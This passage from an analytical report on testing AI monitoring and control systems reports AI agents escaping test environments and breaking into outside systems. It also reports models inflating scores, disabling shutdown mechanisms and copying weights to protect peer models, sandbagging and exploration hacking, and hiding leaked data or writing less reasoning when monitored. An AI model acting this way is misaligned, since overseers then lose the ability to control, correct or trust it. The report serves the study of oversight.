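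The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Anthropic commissioned a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an agent. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be below 0.4%. But if all ten attempts at a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 72 trials and the limit is about 4%. The result is also weak evidence about the monitor itself, because without auto mode the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%.

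### Sampling by suspicion score

Reviewers need far fewer checks if they look where misses are likely. Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged actions scored just below the threshold, and eight of the ten misses are among them. If the team checks 2,000 of these and 2,000 of the other 980,000, it has an 83% chance of finding at least one of the eight. If it spread the same 4,000 checks evenly over all unflagged actions, its chance of finding any miss would be 4%.

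This sample overrepresents suspicious actions, so the team has to reweight the results. Each checked action near the threshold represents five actions (10,000 / 2,000), and each of the others represents 490 (980,000 / 2,000). If reviewers find two misses near the threshold and none elsewhere, the estimate is 2 × 5 + 0 × 490 = 10 misses.

This estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one month. Finding one miss among the low-scoring actions in the sample would add 490 to it. If 2,000 checks of those actions find no harm, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 0.15% on the rate of harm, or about 1,470 misses. Sampling by score is good at finding harm that the monitor gave intermediate scores, but it reveals little about harm that the monitor scored as safe. To find more of that harm, the team can choose actions by another signal, such as a second monitor or user complaints.

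### Planting known cases in live traffic

A team can also plant known harmful actions in live traffic and count how many the monitor flags. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a monitor flags 270 of 300 planted actions, its catch rate on them is 90%, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. If 100 in every million real actions are harmful, the team would have to search three million real actions to find 300 harmful ones.

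Planted actions test the whole route from the agent's log to the reviewer's decision, so they can reveal when an alarm never arrives or a tired reviewer dismisses it. Anthropic's experiment came close to this kind of test, with 1,053 paid testers who worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. In each session, one permission request showed a dangerous command in place of the real one, and approving it did not run anything dangerous. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The monitor's catch rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

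The team needs a confidential list of the cases it planted, so that it can remove them from its statistics on real harm. It should also plant few enough that reviewers don't start treating every alarm as a test. Each planted action has to fit the session around it. If an agent that is renaming files suddenly uploads a password, the monitor may react to the abrupt change rather than to the upload itself.

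### MagicSchool's 21 evaluators

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, ran into the false-alarm problem on a large scale. It uses 21 evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of failure in the tools' answers, such as a mishandled sign of distress, unearned praise or a reply that breaks off. Analysts use the flags to decide whether to change the product. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that a second model re-examined 140,000 flagged failures from six months of use and did not confirm 94% of them. After a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers had not got worse.

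The team made three changes. Most evaluators now run several times on the same answer and flag it only if every run does. Each evaluator now uses the model that best suits its task. The team also made most of the rubrics more lenient, for example by telling the evaluator to pass an answer when the violation is a judgement call. The evaluator of unearned praise used to flag an answer with three phrases of excessive praise. It now flags an answer only if there are at least five and the praise crowds out the teaching.

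The team tested the changes on two synthetic sets. One contained 2,482 answers that a model gave to difficult prompts, and the other contained 570 egregious failures written to be unmistakable.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags on the 2,482 answers | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that proved correct | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Evaluators that caught all their egregious cases | 13 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

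Removing 99% of the false alarms while catching every egregious case is a real achievement, and 88 flags are few enough for analysts to read. But the 49% precision would probably be lower in live traffic, because the prompts were chosen to provoke failures. The team had given up sampling real conversations because failures there were too rare. If failures are a tenth as common in live traffic and the error rates stay the same, precision falls to about 9%, though ordinary conversations may also cause fewer false alarms, which would offset some of the drop. Precision also varied widely between evaluators. Two evaluators that look for malformed and cut-off replies produced 30 of the 43 correct flags and no false alarms. The other 19 evaluators were right on 13 of 58 flags, or 22%.

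The perfect score on egregious failures is weak evidence that the evaluators would catch subtle ones. The team dropped borderline cases from that set, and for most kinds of failure it also dropped cases that AI judges failed to recognise. An evaluator built on similar models was therefore likely to do well. Some evaluators were tested on only 12 cases, and by the paper's calculation, a perfect score on 12 cases is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

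Requiring every run to agree could miss many subtle failures. If each run has a 99.9% chance of flagging an egregious failure, five independent runs will all flag it 99.5% of the time. If each has a 70% chance of flagging a subtle one, all five will flag it only 17% of the time. Runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure is between 17% and 70%, but the study did not measure it. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this trade-off for an offline queue and warn against using the rule in front-line moderation.

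The study's results suggest that performance on egregious cases is a poor guide to performance on other failures. Before the changes, the typical evaluator caught all its egregious cases, yet the evaluators made only 24 correct flags on the 2,482 answers, compared with 43 afterwards. Either the old evaluators missed at least 19 failures, or the audit of their flags, which relied partly on fixed rules, wrongly dismissed some. Nobody labelled the 2,410 answers that the new evaluators left unflagged. If people checked 300 of these at random and found nothing wrong, the evaluators could still have missed about 24 failures.

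### Published figures for monitors in use

Claude Code's developers have published several miss rates for its auto mode, and outsiders have published another. The rates vary widely depending on where the dangerous actions came from.

| Source of the dangerous actions | Number | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real actions by agents at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
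| Commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks added to real coding sessions | not given | 7% |
| Scenarios built to test the limits of permission | 142 | 81% |

The figures come from different versions of the monitor, but differences between the cases probably explain more of the spread. The 52 real actions include only dangerous actions that people noticed, because they came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The experiment with paid testers suggests that the monitor also catches such actions more easily. It blocked 96% of the commands that the testers caught (137 of 143), but only 88% of those they approved (800 of 910). The miss rate on real actions that nobody notices could therefore well be above 17%. Anthropic also tuned the monitor's fast first stage on these 52 cases, so that stage's 6.6% miss rate is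 probably too low.

In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history. A user has clearly not agreed to an attempt to send passwords to a stranger's server, which may be why the monitor missed fewer of the synthetic leaks.

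The 81% comes from an outside test built around this weakness. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the testers placed things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it wasn't. Claude Opus labelled the agent's actions and people verified the labels. Some of the missed actions never reached the monitor, because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside its project without a check. Among the types of action the monitor does check, it missed 70% of the unpermitted actions and blocked 32% of the permitted ones. These figures describe its performance on actions close to the limit of what the user allowed, which an agent may rarely take in ordinary use.

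OpenAI monitors all work in which its model GPT-6 Astra uses tools, inside and outside the company. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of ordinary coding tasks that the monitor flagged, but not the share of harmful actions it caught. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redo the last step with simulated tools, and ran the monitor on the results. At severity 3 or above, the monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. Severity 3 covers actions that a user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a wider misaligned plan. Outside synthetic tests, every severity 4 alarm has been false.

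This simulation had no known positive cases, so the 53% drop in flags shows a drop in harm only if the monitor catches the same share of each model's harmful actions. If it caught less than half as large a share of Astra's harmful actions as of Sol's, the two models could be equally harmful. This matters because the monitor relies on the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less.

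### Measuring how well reasoning can be monitored

Many monitors read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. They can catch a problem there only if the reasoning reveals it, a property researchers call monitorability. OpenAI and several other groups measure monitorability with tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In each test, a monitor reads the reasoning and answers a question about what the model did.

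| Type of test | What the monitor has to detect | Where the positive cases come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervention | Whether an added hint influenced the answer | Researchers add a hint that changes the model's answers |
| Process | Which steps the model took | Tasks with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem |
| Outcome property | Whether the output has a certain property, such as cheating on a coding task | A separate grader finds the property in the output |

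*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which ran six of these tests on 12 models, scores the process tests by catch rate alone. For the other types, the usual score is g-mean², which Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, define as

g-mean² = catch rate × (1 − false-alarm rate).

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1. The score is a fair way to compare models, but it ignores the base rate. The monitor at the start of this section, with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, scores 0.89, as does one with an 89% catch rate and a 0.01% false-alarm rate. On the million actions, the first would have a precision of 0.9% and the second 47%.

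*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains a further difficulty with intervention tests. A positive case is an answer that the model would not have given without the hint, but nobody can observe what it would have answered otherwise. Suppose a model chooses answer C 30% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with one. The hint must have caused at least 50 of those 80 points, or 62.5% of the C answers, but nobody can tell which ones.

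*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that allows for this. It divides the share of C answers that the monitor attributes to the hint by the minimum share that the hint must have caused, and caps the result at 1. If the monitor attributes half of the C answers to the hint, and the hint must have caused at least 62.5% of them, the score is 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. But a monitor that always attributes the answer to the hint gets a perfect score, so the false-alarm rate still needs to be reported separately.

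Researchers also have to discard questions on which the hint has no effect. With 30 answers per condition, a useless hint will sometimes appear to work by chance. If the researchers then score the monitor on those same answers, it seems to miss an influence that was never there. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore describes using one set of answers to select questions and another to score the monitor.

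On these tests, a monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often leaves out the evidence and is sometimes empty. A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra, but in one test this was because Astra was worse at hiding a leak. Both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous blocks of encoded text.

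Monitorability can also change during training. Xiong and colleagues tracked two small models through training on tasks with checkable answers. Most of the gain in g-mean² came in the first 300 of 800 steps. The gain averaged 0.15 when the training material was varied and 0.06 when it was all science. Models trained only on mathematics later lost some of their early gain. Better performance on the tasks did not reliably bring better monitorability.

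Ordinary tests also don't show how a model reasons when it knows that a monitor is reading its reasoning. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy storage service, and a monitor that saw only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added a message saying that this monitor was present, without asking Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks contained no reasoning. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught all of them.

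## Testing a whole monitoring system with a red team

A monitor prevents harm only if its alarms lead somebody to act in time, and a control evaluation tests whether they do. A red team of people, AI models or both plays an AI that is trying to cause a particular harm unnoticed while doing its ordinary work. The defenders run the attacks through the system they intend to use, including the monitor, its threshold, the people who review alarms and the procedure for stopping an agent. The main result is the share of attacks that the system stops before the harm occurs.

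The defenders mix the attacks with ordinary work so that the test also measures false alarms. They set the threshold beforehand so that it produces no more alarms than their reviewers can handle. The reviewers don't know which cases are attacks. The evaluation assumes that the model is trying to attack and measures whether it would succeed, not how likely it is to try, so the result is useful even when nobody is sure of the model's intentions.

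### From the alarm to the response

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks, reviewers confirm 80% of the flagged attacks, and the response stops 95% of the confirmed ones in time. Of 100 attacks, the monitor flags 90, the reviewers confirm 72, and the response stops about 68:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684.

A developer who reported only the monitor's 90% catch rate would overstate the protection by about 22 percentage points. Improving the reviewers would help most, since perfect reviewers would raise the share of attacks stopped to 85.5%, compared with 76% for a perfect monitor.

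The multiplication is exact if the team measures each rate on the cases that passed the previous step. But teams often test the monitor and the reviewers separately, each on a full set of attacks. Multiplying the rates then assumes independence, meaning that reviewers are as likely to recognise an attack that the monitor flags as one that it misses. Without that assumption, the same three rates are compatible with an overall rate anywhere from 65% to 80%. The overall rate is 80% if the monitor and the response fail only on attacks that the reviewers would have dismissed. It is 65% if the three steps fail on entirely different attacks, because the losses of 10%, 20% and 5% then add up.

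Independence matters even more for backup layers, where harm gets through only if every layer fails. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. Layers can also fail together because they depend on the same setting. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's data-labelling vendors used its models without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that one setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so there was no log to reveal that the block was missing.

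The calculation also assumes that the monitor reads every action. Anthropic has monitors that read records of its internal agents' work after the fact. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of one of the company's published risk assessments, one of these monitors reads 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools. If the monitor in the example read 25% of actions, the system would stop only 17% of single-action attacks. The monitor is more likely to read part of a longer attack. If an attack takes ten actions and the monitor samples each one independently, it has a 94% chance of reading at least one at 25% coverage, but only a 2% chance at 0.2%.

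### What monitoring registered in summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report on the incident records what its staff and tools had detected by then.

| Date | What staff or tools noticed | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on doing both |
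| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to the test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert led responders to a server that agents had taken over | OpenAI took the server offline and made repairs, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

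The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, after the first three of these warnings. On 27 June the tool raised an alarm and the responders found its source, but they let the test continue. This would have counted as a success in a control evaluation that ended with the reviewers' diagnosis. On 5 July the response was much stronger, but the leaders responsible for it did not know about the message board or its significance.

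Even a correct response can come too late. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and by 14:43 agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 keys and other secrets in OpenAI's cloud. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed the accounts the agents had created. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

No alarm alerted Anthropic to its incidents before it looked for them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident. By the next day they had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems. The earliest was in April, so it had gone undetected for about three months, as the Office of Rep. Casar pointed out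 in a letter to the company. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins either.

This review missed a fourth incident, from January, because it left out some of the runs that had internet access. In its later assessment, Anthropic describes a much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts, which found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, but four out of four is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 47%, and the staff already knew about those four when they ran the scan.

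Anthropic also replayed the records of the first three incidents through its monitors. New monitors that block escapes from test environments caught the behaviour reliably, Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents, and a new set of offline monitors missed one. Replays provide rare and valuable evidence because they test monitors on real harm. But Anthropic built the blocking monitors after the incidents, and a replay doesn't test the reviewers or the response. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but given what happened on 27 June, the team might not have stopped the test.

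### From "the red team failed" to "the system is safe enough"

If the red team fails to cause harm, developers will want to conclude that the system is safe enough to use. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The red team was at least as able as the deployed model.
2. The red team tried hard enough.
3. The setting was realistic.
4. The deployed system is the one that the red team attacked.
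5. The list of threats was complete.

The claim that a red team is capable enough is easiest to defend if the team includes the deployed model, or a stronger one, working with skilled people. Capability tests also support the claim. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used its own measurements of how long a software task Claude Opus 4.6 could complete when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report on the model. A more direct check is to weaken the monitoring system, for example by switching off one layer, and see whether the red team gets through. If it can't, its failure against the full system is little evidence that the system works. The red team may also prove weaker than the deployed model if a model on the team holds back during the test, or if the developer later deploys a more capable model.

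Evidence of a red team's effort includes the time it spent, the number of different approaches it tried and the access it had. In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, with substantial access to its systems and staff. METR (2026) reports that he found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims of Anthropic's risk report. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had also found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of testing OpenAI's monitoring. Findings like these show that a red team was capable and tried, but they also suggest that a longer exercise would find more.

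Two red teams working separately can help estimate how many weaknesses remain unfound. Suppose one team finds ten weaknesses, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If it found the same share of all weaknesses, there are 8 / 0.4 = 20 in total. The two teams have found 14 different ones, so about six remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. For red teams, the estimate is probably too low, because both teams are likely to find the same easy weaknesses.

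A realistic setting has real tools, ordinary tasks and reviewers working their normal shifts. Reviewers are the hardest part to reproduce. People who know a test is under way tend to be more alert, and a short test doesn't tire them. In long sessions, Anthropic's paid testers blocked far fewer dangerous commands than they had at the start. Stopping an agent in an exercise also disrupts no real work, while stopping a real project can set it back by days, so people may hesitate more in practice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from another kind of review. Automated monitors had correctly flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

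The system a red team tests can differ from the deployed one in ways that are easy to overlook. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, three days after publication to clarify that the red team had tested only one key component of the monitoring system. A monitoring system may also not cover every place where the model runs. In a case that ai.rud.is describes, agents outside Anthropic's monitoring deleted many computing jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone.

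The summer incidents exposed the same gap. OpenAI's agents took their test without the safeguards that protect its products. When OpenAI later ran its product's reviewing model on some of their records, the model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Anthropic had strengthened its monitoring of internal agents in the spring but, by its own account, that monitoring did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had generally checked only a sample of those records afterwards. To show that monitoring is in place wherever the model runs, a developer needs a list of all those places and the monitors that cover them, because further attacks on a well-protected system can't reveal where monitoring is missing.

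A red team tests only the threats on its list, so it cannot show that the list is complete. Anthropic did not anticipate the summer incidents in its tests before release. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Developers can ask outsiders to write their own list of threats before they see the official one. They can also check whether each new incident fits a threat already on the list. If several don't, the list is probably missing other threats too.

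### Why the rule of three does not apply

If a red team makes 300 attempts and all of them fail, the rule of three doesn't show that an attack has less than a 3/300, or 1%, chance of success. The rule needs a random sample of the attempts that the deployed model would make, and the red team chose its own.

Suppose there are 50 ways to attack a system, of which 49 always fail and one always works. A red team that thinks of only the 49 can make 300 attempts without success. A model that picked one of the 50 at random would succeed 2% of the time, twice the 1% limit suggested by 300 failures, and a model that worked out which one to use would succeed every time. Red-team attempts are also rarely independent, since many are variations on the same few ideas.

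The formula can also understate the evidence. A skilled team concentrates on the attacks most likely to work, so its 300 failed attacks may be stronger evidence than 300 failed random attacks. The difference depends on the team's ability and effort, which the formula doesn't include. The rule does apply if a model generates independent attacks under fixed instructions, but the limit then covers only that model's success rate with those instructions.

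An average success rate can hide one strategy that works much more often than the others. Suppose a red team tries 20 strategies 15 times each and succeeds three times, always with the same strategy. The average success rate is 1%, but that strategy worked 20% of the time, and an attacker that learned this would use it again. The developer should report the best strategy's success rate as well as the average. The highest of 20 measured rates is probably too high because of luck, so the team should measure that strategy again on new attempts.

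### Safety cases and risk reports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to submit safety cases to regulators. A safety case for an AI agent might start from the claim that the agent is very unlikely to sabotage its developer's code. One supporting argument could be that monitoring would stop any attempt in time, and each of the five premises would then need evidence.

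Setting out the argument this way shows how doubts add up. If a developer is 90% confident in each of the five premises and the doubts are independent, it should be only 59% confident that all five hold (0.9⁵). The remaining 41% is the chance that at least one premise fails, not the chance of disaster. If a premise fails, the red team's result no longer supports the conclusion, but the system may still be safe for other reasons, such as the model not trying to cause harm.

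Anthropic's risk reports combine several such reasons. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) drew on capability tests, audits of the model's behaviour and monitoring data. It concluded that this evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that would require long, reliable work without detection, and weaker reassurance about others. Anthropic also set conditions for applying the argument to later models, which Claude Opus 4.1 met but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Such conditions stop a developer from quietly reusing an old result for a model that the red team never considered.

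Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 describes several layers of monitoring, including automatic checks of Claude Code use, reviews of code changes and security monitoring. It also describes the response to what they find. The report covers only harm caused largely by the model's own actions, so its conclusion does not apply to deliberate misuse by people.

An incident can change a risk rating even when the argument for that rating still seems to hold. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Raising the rating was a sensible precaution, because a surprising incident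 is evidence that one of the premises may be wrong, even if nobody yet knows which. Offensive hacking did more than anything else to change the assessment, but the report still had no separate rating for it.

Risk reports also go out of date quickly. Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report's coverage date was 15 July, a month before publication, which he now considers a long time.

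### Outside reviews and the EU code of practice

Outside reviewers can check evidence that the public cannot see. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 report and reviewed two versions of it. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines another Anthropic risk report, Anthropic also shared an internal review and some results of its internal monitoring. This kind of access lets reviewers assess whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but they still depend partly on what the developer measured and chose to share.

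A review can validate only the parts of a monitoring system that it examines. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face incident. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, which were so long that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though these were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The review didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, so the report is good evidence of what the agents did but can't show whether OpenAI would respond better to the next alarm.

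METR wants regular outside assessments throughout the industry. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with several companies. The participants had no right to approve the published report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

Developers can also use such evidence under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and lists loss of control among the risks to assess. It also calls for independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office on their evaluations and safeguards, and explain why they consider the remaining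 risk acceptable. A control evaluation could support such a report as it supports a safety case, and would depend on the same five premises.

The Act's duties for these models apply when a developer places a model on the EU market, so they may not cover models used only internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the model that did most of the work in that incident, which OpenAI had built for internal research and never intended to release.

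## Evaluators that underperform on purpose

Ordinary validation relies on the assumption that an evaluator will behave in use as it did in the test. This is reasonable for errors caused by missing evidence, lack of skill or bias, because those causes are present in both settings. The assumption can fail for an evaluator that sandbags (misreports on purpose).

Suppose a judge misreports one case in 1,000. The chance that a 500-item test includes no such case is

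0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

A tester would need about 3,000 items for a 95% chance of including even one deliberate mistake, and would probably not recognise it, because it would look much like the judge's other mistakes. A judge with an ordinary error rate of 5% makes about 150 unintentional mistakes on 3,000 items.

This calculation assumes that whatever prompts the judge to misreport appears as often in the test as in real work. If the judge misreports only when it sees signs of real use, such as a live customer account, and the test has none, testing a million items will reveal no more than testing 500. The tester then has to change how the judge interprets its situation, or work on the model directly by training it or examining its internal activity.

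### A red-team model that holds back

In a control evaluation, sandbagging by the red team makes a weak monitoring system look strong. Suppose a model on the red team could get 40 of 100 attacks past the system but deliberately botches 35 of them. The developer will conclude that the system stops 95% of attacks, when the true figure is 60%.

Having a red-team model attack a weakened system may not reveal that it is underperforming on purpose, because a model that can tell the weakened system from the full one may succeed against the first and hold back against the second. Comparing the model with other attackers is a better test. If people or an older model beat the full system with a method that the suspect model knows well but never tried, the suspect model was either holding back or badly prompted. If every attacker fails, the result is less informative, especially when the suspect model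 is much more capable than the others.

The developer can also train the model to attack by rewarding each success. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by UK AISI, describes how a model can defeat this training by almost never attacking well, a strategy known as exploration hacking. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes shows, so the training has little to reinforce.

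### Judges that know what their verdicts will cause

The most direct evidence on judges comes from Gupta and colleagues, who found that one judge became more lenient after reading about the consequences of its scores. Three models judged the same 1,520 responses under each of four prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments. One prompt mentioned no consequences. In the others, the judge read that low scores would send the evaluated model back for retraining, that low scores would remove it permanently, or that high scores would bring it to millions of users.

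Under the promise of deployment, detection of borderline harm fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. This was the largest change on the two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, so its size is probably partly due to chance. On WildGuard's borderline responses, the same judge with the same prompt became slightly stricter (34.9% to 37.2%). Averaged over both benchmarks and all types of response, the share of responses that judges flagged fell by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the prompt.

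Gupta and colleagues report that judges did not become stricter in 58 of 72 comparisons on these benchmarks, and calculate that chance would almost never produce so many. Their full results show 56, including ten with no change. The calculation also treats the comparisons as independent, but a judge's three results for each set of responses share one baseline. If the judge happened to be strict in the baseline run, it will look more lenient in all three.

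Most of the leniency comes from HarmBench, where judges flagged fewer responses in 30 comparisons and more in 3. On WildGuard, they flagged fewer in 16 and more in 13. The figure of 58 out of 72 is therefore weaker evidence of a general tendency towards leniency than it appears.

The experiment needed another control. The consequence prompts all added a notice headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", and any such notice might have changed the verdicts. An equally long notice about something irrelevant, such as where the records would be stored, would show how much of the effect comes from the consequences. On HarmBench, judges also flagged fewer of the safe responses in eight of nine comparisons, so part of the effect may be a general reluctance to answer "unsafe".

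Judges were lenient when told that high scores would get the evaluated model deployed, though Gupta and colleagues had expected them to be strict. This leniency could still be strategic, since a judge that wanted to help the model would also score it generously. The threat of permanent removal is a better test of this motive. A protective judge should be most lenient under that threat, but the average shift was 2.6 points, compared with 3.0 for each of the other two prompts.

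Sensitivity to context explains these results at least as well as a strategy of protecting the model does. Reversing the rule, so that models with high safety scores face removal and models with low scores stay in use, could separate these explanations. A judge protecting the model would then become stricter, while one that grows lenient whenever a prompt mentions consequences would stay lenient.

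The claim that the judge's reasoning never mentioned the consequences depends on a keyword search of 4,560 pieces of reasoning. A search like this misses paraphrases, such as "this model might be switched off". It is also odd that the search found no matches at all, because the list included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which ought to turn up occasionally in reasoning about harmful content. The tables contain only 9 to 13 of this judge's 80 verdicts in each MT-Bench comparison, so some of its output may be missing. Reading a random sample of the reasoning would have been a simple check.

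Whatever the cause, a team can easily reduce the risk by leaving the consequences of the judge's verdicts out of its prompt. The judge may still infer them from the material it reads, particularly if it monitors an agent whose files mention an upcoming review.

### Protecting another model from shutdown

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, studied whether models misreport to protect another model from shutdown. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, routine tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if done as instructed. In one task, the model had to score 20 of the other model's outputs, which were bad enough to fail, and a low total would mean the other model was retired.

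All eight models protected the other model in some way, although nobody had asked them to and they had learned only about past dealings with it. They inflated scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the other model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. The rate of such behaviour reached 99% in some conditions and was generally higher when the other model had been cooperative. Because 99% is the highest figure across several behaviours, a developer can't use it to estimate how often a typical judge would inflate a score.

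Such results can depend on prompt wording. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes Google DeepMind research that traced earlier cases of blackmail and other resistance to shutdown largely to prompts stressing the importance of the model's goal. That explanation fits Potter and colleagues' experiments less well, because their prompts gave the models no goal that required protecting another model. But some scenarios included a file about the two models' relationship, with a trust score out of ten, which may have been a hint about what the experimenters were looking for.

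Other researchers repeated the experiments on five of the eight models, with 50 runs in each condition. They confirmed most of the trends, but the effects were not always the same size. Their rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, while some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

They then replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how much the models protected AI systems and people. With 50 runs per condition, an experiment can easily miss a 15-point difference between two rates near 50%, so models may still treat the two somewhat differently. But the result makes it less likely that the models are especially loyal to other AI systems, and more likely that they are reluctant to give harmful verdicts in general.

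The two explanations call for different remedies. If the evaluator is reluctant to harm anyone, hiding the consequences of its verdicts should help. If it favours other AI systems, a team would also need to hide that an AI did the work, which is hard when the monitor reads an agent's commands. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the institute behind the original study, warns that a monitor with this tendency could become reluctant to flag failures or recommend a shutdown. The newsletter uses "peer-preservation" to describe the behaviour, without claiming that the models have genuine intent.

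In the replication, the misbehaviour was often easy to see in the reasoning. When Kimi K2.5 protected another model, its reasoning contained both an acknowledgement that this conflicted with its instructions and a justification in 99% of cases, according to a model that classified the records. A second monitor that read this reasoning could have caught most of these cases. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 less protective, so changing the amount of reasoning is not a dependable fix.

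### Making the absence of oversight believable

A tester can look for sandbagging by giving an evaluator the same material with and without an apparent reason to misreport. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it can fail if the evaluator treats the scenario as a test and reports accurately in both conditions.

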